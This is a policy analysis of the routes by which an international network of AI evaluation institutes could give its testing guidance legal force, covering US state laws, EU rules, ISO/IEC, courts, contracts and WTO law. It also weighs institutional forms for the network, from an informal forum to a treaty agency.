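A government that comments on a Network draft will want to know whether the final text could bind its companies. The Network cannot bind anyone, but a legislature, regulator, court or customer can give legal effect to a document meant only as advice, without permission from the body that wrote it. National regulators did this with the IAEA's standards. Since September 2025, three American states have passed AI laws that refer to standards, and the European Union has its own rules for turning technical texts into legal benchmarks.

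### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

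According to a summary from the Governor of California (2025), companies must describe how they have incorporated these standards. This sounds stricter than the law's text, which a developer could probably satisfy by explaining that it had considered a standard and decided against it. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

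The law has more force once a developer has made a promise, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would follow the Network's best practice document, California could enforce the document against that developer. The developer could later drop the promise if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would still advise it to promise little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) presents the law as its sponsor's retreat from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting.

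SB 53 can turn guidance directly into a legal duty in one area, incident reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's procedure, and it breaks Californian law if it does not. The incident practices that NIST and two other federal agencies issued in October 2026 cover reporting, so they might qualify if they are strict enough. The state could designate a Network text only if an American federal agency reissued it.

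New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards. This leaves less room for a vague description, but the clause still does not name a standard.

Illinois joined them on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, so a developer can probably write one framework for all of them and would then have to keep its promises in all three. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which gives a promise to follow a test method more weight because an outsider checks whether the company kept it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that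 the audits begin in January 2028 and that the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

All of this depends on developers choosing to cite the Network's text and on Congress not overriding the state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

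### Rules for auditors and evaluators

Two more Californian laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the people who check AI systems and come closer to regulating test methods. Under the stricter one, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California from January 2029 without registering with the state. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

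When registering, an auditor must submit an operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies. The law mentions ISO and NIST as possible sources. The auditor must also follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, where these are available. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General.

An auditor therefore has to use a standard when a suitable one exists, which makes AB 1405 stronger than SB 53 in this respect. But the law does not define "widely recognized", so a regulation or a court may have to settle whether a twenty-page document from ten governments and regulators qualifies. The law's list of sources is open-ended and does not mention the Network. NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, from which the Network took much of its text, may enter Californian practice more easily than the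 Network's version.

The other law, SB 813, is voluntary. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must identify and consider existing standards, guidelines and best practices, including those from government agencies. Most of the Network's members are government agencies, so California would apparently have to consider their document whether or not it counted as a standard.

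The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The Network could send its document to these groups now, at almost no cost. But the agency only has to consider the document, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation.

An early, private draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would require the largest developers to undergo outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes evaluators registered with the Commerce Department who would regularly review each developer and its models and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department would need a way to tell competent evaluators from bad ones, and could require evaluators to follow a published method. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so a weak federal registry might replace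 a stronger Californian one.

Congress could also have NIST write the rules. Representative Gottheimer's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to develop and maintain standards for the secure use of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. The other Network members could influence such a standard only by persuading NIST.

### The European Code and harmonised standards

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already contains criteria for evaluations. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its best practice document that Appendix 3 of this chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

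- internal validity, meaning that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test;
- external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test;
- reproducibility, meaning that others who repeat the test get consistent results.

These criteria are too general to guide an evaluator's day-to-day work. The Network's document fills in some of the detail, and the Commission could accept a test that followed it as evidence of rigour without changing the Code. The Network's document cites the Code, which is a year older and does not cite the Network. A later edition of the Code could do so, since the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions of codes in light of emerging standards.

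The Code binds nobody directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. This is a burden because the Commission can now fine a company that fails to convince it.

Harmonised standards carry more legal weight. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write one, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private bodies write it.

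This would be the most effective way to put a test method into practice in Europe, but it is slow, and the Network has no seat on the committees. The Commission's 2023 request to the two bodies concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. The AI Act as adopted also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself in some cases, such as when the standards bodies turn down a request or deliver late. Public experts would have more influence over such a text.

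The quickest European route to legal force is the implementing act on how the Commission carries out its own evaluations. The Commission would mainly be committing itself to a method, so it would not have to wait for a standards body or a company's signature.

### Adoption by ISO and IEC

The Network could also hand its text to the consensus bodies. Singapore, a Network member already active in those bodies, is seeking an international standard for testing generative AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*.

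In ISO and IEC, national standards bodies vote, so an institute has to work through its own country's delegation. A draft passes the main ballot if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Development usually takes eighteen months to three years. Institutes in several Network countries could form an influential bloc by joining the drafting group and proposing the same wording.

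The joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology has a faster procedure, which lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly for a ballot. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard this way in 2021. The Network would first need approval as a submitter, which could be awkward for a group without a permanent secretariat or clear ownership of its texts.

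The Network would lose control of the document at ISO, where Chinese and other national bodies could change or reject it. Companies would also have more influence, because they supply many of the experts in national delegations. The result could well be a vague compromise. In return, the text would gain a recognised status that other routes to legal force rely on. American agencies prefer consensus standards, Californian law names ISO, and European bodies often adopt ISO texts as their own.

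### Courts and reasonable care

After an accident, a court may use guidance that no legislature has adopted. In most American negligence cases, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A published best practice helps show what a careful company would have done. The company can also cite it as evidence that it did what experts advised.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and their owner argued that few tug companies supplied them. The federal appeals court held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could likewise lose a case even if its competitors tested just as badly, particularly if ten public institutions had published a better method.

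Under California's SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not make anyone liable merely for failing to meet such a standard.

Courts act only after somebody has suffered harm, and a judgment may take years. The injured person must also show that better testing would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if no available test could have detected the danger. The threat of a lawsuit can still change a company's behaviour earlier, because its lawyers will ask whether its testers followed the published guidance.

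### Purchasing rules and contracts

A customer can make guidance binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, issued in 2015, advises organisations outside the government on protecting sensitive government information. The Defense Department wrote it into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met the cybersecurity terms of contracts with the department and NASA.

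Governments that buy AI models could ask for an evaluation that follows the Network's document. This would need no new law, and all ten members could do it at once. Private buyers may do something similar. Baker Botts advise companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, and expect these subjects to shape future contracts.

Contracts bind only their signatories, and a small country's ministry has little bargaining power over a company that is short of computing capacity and has plenty of other customers. The American government has far more bargaining power, but its purchasing officials would look first for a consensus standard. A contract also doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

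### Trade law and the openness test

World trade law can push governments to adopt an international standard. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards "as a basis for their technical regulations", unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Peru used this rule to challenge the European Union, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. The Codex Alimentarius, a set of voluntary international food standards, allowed other species to carry the name if the label added a qualifier. Peru won on appeal in 2002, and the EU had to change its law.

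The Network's texts would probably not count as international standards. The leading case is *US–Tuna II* (2012), which concerned American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels. Mexico argued that the United States should have based the rules on a definition from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because the agreement's parties were not an international standardising body. Such a body must be open to the relevant institutions of at least all WTO members, and a country could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties invited it by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body found too little evidence of that.

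The Network has the same weakness because it has no published admission rule and one member may be able to block a newcomer. Its members represent 35 countries, counting every EU state, while the WTO has 166 members. A small group can still qualify, but the Appellate Body said that wide participation makes others more likely to recognise a body's work on standards. The drafting must also be open, so a right to comment on a finished text would not be enough.

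The Network could meet trade law's test for an international standard-setting body by letting any WTO member's institute join on published terms. If it does not, China's World AI Cooperation Organization could meet the test first by admitting every state that applies and then writing its own standards. Network members might then face the argument that trade law obliges them to base their rules on those standards.

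It is also uncertain how much of AI the agreement covers. It deals with products, so it would apply to a rule about the model inside a car or a medical device. A chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and services fall under a separate WTO agreement with weaker provisions on standards. Under that agreement, the WTO only has to take account of international standards when it judges certain domestic rules, and a footnote repeats the openness test. The European Union notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2021, which suggests it thought the product agreement covered at least part of the law.

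Even a clear breach might have no consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments to it. A government that loses the first ruling can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, unless it has joined the substitute arrangement some members have set up. Trade law therefore gives the Network a reason to become more open, but little immediate help in getting its texts adopted.

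### One recommendation through every route

When evaluators adjust a test to bring out a model's abilities, the Network advises them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded. If an evaluator rewords a prompt twelve times and the score rises from 31 to 58 per cent, a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the evaluator stopped because further changes no longer helped or because the money ran out.

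| Route | What would still have to happen | Who would then have to keep the record |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois law | A developer promises it in its framework | That developer |
| AB 1405 | The practice counts as a widely recognised standard | Registered auditors whose audits include such a test |
| SB 813 | California makes it a criterion for designation | Auditors that want the designation |
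| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress passes it and the Commerce Department requires the practice | Registered evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission treats the record as necessary for reproducibility | Signatories with the most capable models |
| EU harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC write it and the Commission publishes the reference | Providers that want the presumption of conformity |
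| ISO and IEC | National bodies approve it | Nobody, until a law or contract cites it |
| Courts | Somebody sues and a court finds that careful developers keep such records | The defendant, by paying damages for not having done so |
| Contracts | A buyer asks for it | The supplier |
| WTO agreement | The Network becomes open enough and governments regulate AI products | Nobody directly; governments would have to start from it when writing rules |

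The Network wrote its advice for outside evaluators, but several of these routes cover developers instead. The recommendation still mostly applies, because developers also adjust prompts and settings when they test their own models. The change of audience would matter more for advice that assumes the tester is independent.

AB 1405 may come close to requiring the record whatever the Network does. A registered auditor must keep any documentation "necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results" for at least ten years. An auditor who reported the 58 per cent figure could hardly justify it without the final prompt and settings. The requirement is less certain to cover the twelve earlier versions, because the auditor might argue that they were not part of the basis for the result. The Network's document would settle the point if a court or the Californian agency used it to interpret the law.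 A developer's promise under SB 53 would be easier to obtain, but it would cover only that developer, and only for as long as the developer kept it.

In Europe, the Commission could reach a similar result by interpreting a word already in the Code. It would not need the other members' agreement, but their endorsement of the practice would help if a company complained that the Commission was asking for something unusual.

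None of these routes would normally make the institutes keep the record in their own tests. Their governments could simply instruct them to.

### Freezing weak methods into law

The main objection to giving the Network's guidance legal force is that testing methods are immature and laws are hard to change. American rules on workplace air illustrate the problem. In 1968 an association of government hygienists published a list of recommended limits on airborne chemicals, and in 1971 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, made that list binding. The hygienists kept revising their advice, but OSHA did not try to update hundreds of the binding limits together until 1989. A court struck down that whole revision in 1992, and most of the 1968 limits still apply.

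An AI test could become obsolete within a year, and the Network did not intend some of its advice as rules. For example, it gives rough percentages for dividing up test questions. If a regulator made those percentages mandatory, evaluators with very large question sets would have to waste good questions. The document also leaves some issues open, so a court that treated it as complete would find no answer on them.

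One remedy is a dated reference, in which the law cites a particular edition. Companies then know exactly what they must do, and nobody can change their duties without a public decision, but the text can still become outdated. An undated reference always points to the latest edition, which keeps the law current but lets the group that writes the text change the law. A legislature may reasonably refuse to give that power to a group that includes foreign officials. American federal agencies must use dated references, because their rules allow them to incorporate only the edition they have approved. A dated reference also has to identify an edition, and the Network's document has no version number.

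As a compromise, the statute could state the general duty and let a regulator name the current edition of the Network's guidance by public notice, much as South Korea's science minister can specify how developers must carry out their duties. The regulator could then replace an outdated method in weeks, after checking what the Network had changed.

The Californian laws contain other safeguards. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available, so an auditor could argue that an obsolete test was no longer appropriate. A law could also let a company use a different method if the company showed it was at least as good, as Britain's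 nuclear regulator allows for IAEA guides.

OSHA had the power to change its limits, but its revision failed in court because the agency had not justified each new limit separately. A review clause would not have been enough to save the revision. A law that cites AI test methods should therefore also specify how much evidence a regulator needs to replace one. If the law requires too much, companies that prefer the old test can keep it in force by going to court.

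## Institutional forms the network could take

A law that cites a test method usually has to name an edition of it, so someone must number the editions, correct mistakes and decide when an edition is out of date. The Network has no permanent office to do this. Proposals for its future range from leaving it roughly as it is to creating a new agency by treaty.

| Form | Who drafts | Who approves | Who pays | What a member owes |
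|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal forum, as now | Institute staff, led by a coordinator | Members, apparently by consensus | Each institute covers its own costs | Nothing |
| Forum with a secretariat | Working groups, helped by permanent staff | Members with a vote | Members, through fees or voluntary contributions | Money or staff time |
| Supplier of drafts to ISO and IEC | Institutes, then ISO and IEC experts | National standards bodies | Institutes for the draft, standards bodies for the rest | Work with its own national delegation |
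| Regulators' council | Regulators and testers together | Regulators | Members, through fees | Putting agreed texts into effect at home |
| Treaty agency | Agency staff and government experts | A board or assembly of states | States, on a fixed scale | Whatever the treaty requires, perhaps including inspections |

The forms can overlap. A forum with a secretariat could also send its drafts to ISO, for example.

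### What a coordinator can do

The United States was the Network's first chair in November 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce. Britain took the more modest title of Network Coordinator in December 2025. The UK government described the role broadly as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. Two months later, UK AISI set itself the specific task of turning the members' shared lessons into more detailed best practice documents during its year as coordinator. The Network finished the first document in July 2026.

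A coordinator with its own technical staff can evidently get a text written. It can call meetings, circulate drafts and chase members who are slow to reply. But it does this at its own expense and cannot promise anything beyond its term. For example, whoever is coordinator when NIST finishes its draft on benchmark evaluations will have to decide whether to revise the Network's advice to match.

Neither the December 2025 announcement nor UK AISI's account of the July meeting names the Network's coordinator for 2027 or explains how the members will choose one. Britain might want to stay on, because it will hold the G20 presidency that year and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges it to lead cooperation on AI among countries other than the United States and China. The presidency could instead draw British officials away from the Network, since the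 government already plans to discuss AI standards at the G20.

Rotating the network's leadership would let each member take a turn setting the agenda. But *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website by the think tank The Future Society, warns that rotation could cause shifting priorities and institutional "memory loss". *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) makes a similar point about summits that a host country runs with a small support team.

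*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. This criticism fits the Network's testing better than its publications. The American centre missed the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but the July document, which appeared about three months after the paper, draws heavily on the centre's work.

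### Lessons from the internet

Some writers think the lack of a centre is a strength. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a federated network of AI institutes with a common format for reporting incidents, shared test methods and regional groups. It argued that governments could begin without waiting for political agreement. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, likewise points to the internet, where separate organisations run different parts. For instance, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let networks exchange data, and regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify connected devices.

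The IETF sets standards without a treaty, but it still has paid administrative staff and an editor who publishes each standard as a numbered document. Engineers never alter a published document; if they change their minds, they issue a new one that replaces it. The Network could adopt this system without giving anyone authority over its members.

The IETF also has an advantage that the Network cannot copy, because manufacturers must follow internet standards if their equipment is to communicate with anyone else's. An evaluator can ignore a test protocol and still get a score, and most customers will not notice the difference. Distributed cooperation can produce good test methods, but somebody would still have to give evaluators a reason to use them.

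### A small secretariat

Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Network "is not a standard-setting body" and proposed a modest secretariat to support it, with members still making the decisions. The most experienced institutes, then the British and American ones, would hold permanent places, and one to three other members would rotate. Standing working groups would handle ongoing subjects, with temporary groups for single projects.

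Giving the US a permanent place looks less attractive after the US centre's upheavals in 2026. Problems at particular institutes can disrupt an office that depends on them. The members could instead appoint a head who works for all of them, and lend that person staff for two or three years at a time.

Money should not be a serious obstacle. If the office cost £1 million a year, that would be about 1.5 per cent of UK AISI's budget, and split equally, each of the ten members would pay £100,000. Adan and colleagues suggest that a more developed Network might set contributions by a formula that accounts for national income. On that basis, the United States would owe a little under half.

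In a report funded by Microsoft, CSIS argued that each member's influence should match its contribution. This would reward effort, but if fees were based on national income, it would also give the United States and the European Union control of the Network. The members could avoid this by basing fees on income but giving each member one vote.

*Safer together* compares two locations for a permanent office. A single host country could offer buildings and good local contacts, though other members might suspect it of favouring its own priorities. An international organisation such as the OECD or the UN would bring credibility, legal immunity and an established way of sharing costs. But it would probably be slower, pay less attention to the most advanced models and make it harder for companies to share theirs.

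The OECD already houses the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes standards against money laundering. The G7 countries founded the task force in 1989 without a treaty, and it issued its first forty recommendations the following year. China, India and Singapore have since joined, though none belongs to the OECD. Governments comply largely because the task force inspects them and publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. The Network could fairly easily set up a similar secretariat at the OECD, but it has no comparable way to put pressure on governments.

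### Drafts for ISO and IEC

Those who doubt the Network's right to issue standards often suggest that it should write them for other organisations. An earlier Atlantic Council article concluded that the Network lacked the mandate to produce global standards and should advise the organisations that have one. The article cited NIST's work with ISO and IEC on cybersecurity and privacy.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups that might write standards. She judges them on how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept their work, and how much technical expertise they have.

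| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI | Low | High | Low |

Fort suggests using both the Seoul group and the subcommittee because their strengths complement each other. The institutes would agree on a text and then submit it to ISO and IEC. She also wants them to advise their countries' delegations. Most national standards bodies lack in-depth knowledge of AI and rely on people in the field, so companies can gain too much influence over them unless others supply the expertise.

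Fort warned that most institutes, UK AISI in particular, would need a wider mandate and more staff. The mandate is less of a problem now that South Korea's law lists standardisation among its institute's tasks and the British government has given UK AISI standards work for the G20. Most of the smaller institutes still have few people to spare for committee meetings.

A disagreement about content would be harder to settle. Fort thinks that like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds, meaning the level of danger at which a developer must act. Adan and colleagues would let others decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence. Later events support their view, as the members have not even agreed on when an evaluation needs a risk model.

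### A council of regulators

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats the Network as one phase in building an international agency. Countries would write the methods their institutes agreed on into national rules, while AI summits dealt with broader policy. A regulators' council would make this a regular arrangement, as ICH did for medicines.

One possible model is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a council that bank supervisors have had since 1974. It agrees on how much capital banks should hold. Its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to implementing them at home. The Bank for International Settlements provides its secretariat, which consists mostly of staff on loan from the members.

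An AI council could hardly start with all ten Network members, because only the European Commission and South Korea's science ministry have the necessary powers. A British regulator would be a third member, and ICH also began with three markets. The other institutes could send technical advisers, and take full seats if their countries passed laws giving them these powers. The council would start without the United States, which has no federal regulator for frontier models, so American officials would have little say over rules that applied mainly to American companies.

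Some people would welcome an authority over AI companies that is independent of both the United States and China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy advisers discussed one at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026. One adviser said that a call from Canada alone to pause AI development would achieve nothing, because the country lacks the right chips, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States.

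Countries outside the two leading powers have some leverage because they have hundreds of millions of customers, but they have much less control over the evidence. The US government temporarily stopped foreign institutes from testing American models in 2026 and could do so again if it disliked the council's plans. The council could still set conditions for selling a model, but it might have to write them with little experience of the newest systems.

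### A treaty agency

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes functions an international body for AI might have, including writing safety standards, helping countries apply them, and auditing or licensing developers to check that they comply. The more of these functions governments hand over, the more they need a treaty. Experts can publish a standard without a treaty, but foreign auditors have no right to enter a company's offices without one.

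In September 2026, Norway and Finland led a call for control of frontier AI models and for UN member states to work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The scientists who proposed a containment body in October also wanted it to keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public, according to Report.

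Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing, common standards and incident reports, but has doubts about the new institution. He is more worried that governments depend on a few companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He would build up expertise in many places before creating an agency. An agency without its own expertise would have to get its evidence from the same companies.

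Treaties need not take decades. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD official, points out that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. They signed its founding agreement in November 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. But the article also notes that such agreements can be fragile, since President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2021 global minimum tax on companies, which the OECD had brokered, as soon as he returned to office.

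An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify an AI treaty, and Trump has said he opposes global rules that could constrain AI. An agency could begin without the United States, but it would then have no right to inspect the leading developers in their home country. Other standard-setters would still be needed under a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty and predicts that ISO and IEC will continue their work.

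### Would a more formal network work worse?

ISO and IEC already have an AI committee, so a formal Network could duplicate its work. According to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the committee had led international standardisation on AI since 2017 and was responsible for 33 published standards. ANSI, the American standards institute, runs the committee's secretariat, and an American chairs it. US officials may see little reason to strengthen a second body in which they have less influence. CSIS adds that the same small group of government specialists has to attend all the international meetings on AI.

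How much the Network's work would overlap with that of existing standards bodies depends on which standards it writes. Fort found in 2024 that these bodies had mostly worked on vocabulary and on AI in general, and had more recently turned to risk management. They had done much less on testing frontier models. If the Network kept to test methods, their work would seldom overlap. A Network standard on how companies should organise risk management would waste effort by duplicating what standards bodies are already doing.

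Formal procedures also take time. The July document came out about seven months after the San Diego meeting. Two months for public comments and another month for written replies would have made it ten, which is a long time in a field where some tests become obsolete within a year. The delay matters less for general rules about records and reporting, which stay useful for longer. Working groups could publish the details of particular tests as technical notes and replace them without consulting everyone. A secretariat might save time, because institute staff now have to fit drafting around their own testing.

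Politics is a more troublesome objection, because governments care more about a body once its decisions matter. Fort reports that critics have faulted the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for weak procedures that let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants left, including major American companies. Yet the Network is already political despite being informal, since NIST has promised to advocate for American interests there. Published drafts and written replies would make it easier to see when a government had changed a text for political reasons, but they could not stop a government from ordering its experts to stay away.

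Developers' trust is most valuable to UK AISI, which has no legal power to obtain models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the Network as a whole access to unreleased models. Companies might share less if they knew ten members would see the results, one of which can now fine them. Some institutes may also protect secrets less well than others. Most of the companies operate in Britain and the United States, so they have more reason to cooperate with those governments than with a network that has no power over them.

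These are good reasons to keep access agreements between individual companies and institutes, but not reasons to reject a common method. The secretariat would not need to hold a model or see a test result that identified a company. Governments can share sensitive findings through smaller groups, as Britain and Canada intend to do through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026)). Developers could join working groups as observers and comment on drafts. Some might still object to a method that made their models look more dangerous, so a standard-setter has to be able to overrule them.

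### The smallest change that would be enough

The Network could become a standard-setter for test methods if its members made two decisions at one meeting. First, they would adopt a short procedure for issuing texts in the Network's name. Each text would have a numbered edition, a published draft, a comment period, written replies to comments, a recorded decision and a review date. Second, the members would commit their institutes to following each text in their own tests or publishing their reasons for departing from it.

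The promise to use the texts matters more than the procedure, because without it the Network would only be publishing better-organised advice. The promise would give every text users from the first day, and the Network could learn from them which instructions did not work. Private evaluators would have a practical reason to use the texts too, because governments could then compare their reports with official ones. Developers would have no new duties until a law or a contract imposed them.

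The members could begin with the rule that evaluators must record every change they make to a test while trying to bring out a model's abilities. The July document already recommends this, anyone with access to the records can check compliance, and the rule does not depend on a particular benchmark. Two or three people could maintain the texts at first. No parliament would have to pass a law, although ministers would probably want to approve the commitment to follow the rule.

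If the Network still decides by consensus, all ten members would have to agree. Three of them matter most.

The United States supplied much of the existing text and is home to most of the leading developers. Its officials could accept the promise as consistent with their instructions, because it would bind government testers, not companies. They would almost certainly insist on an exemption for classified tests.

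The European Commission could later adopt the method as part of its enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission would have to remain free to depart from a text that conflicted with the Act, and the duty to give reasons would allow this.

Britain has the largest testing staff and maintains Inspect, the software that many evaluators use. If the network became a standard-setting body, Britain would have to let nine other members, and anyone who commented on a draft, influence how its own institute works.

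If the United States refused to adopt a common testing method, the other nine members could still go ahead. CSIS noted that the Network could let members opt in to a decision instead of requiring everyone to agree. Without the United States, the nine would have less experience with the strongest models and might lose the help of the American centre's specialists. American developers would still have to deal with the common method if the Commission used it to test their models.
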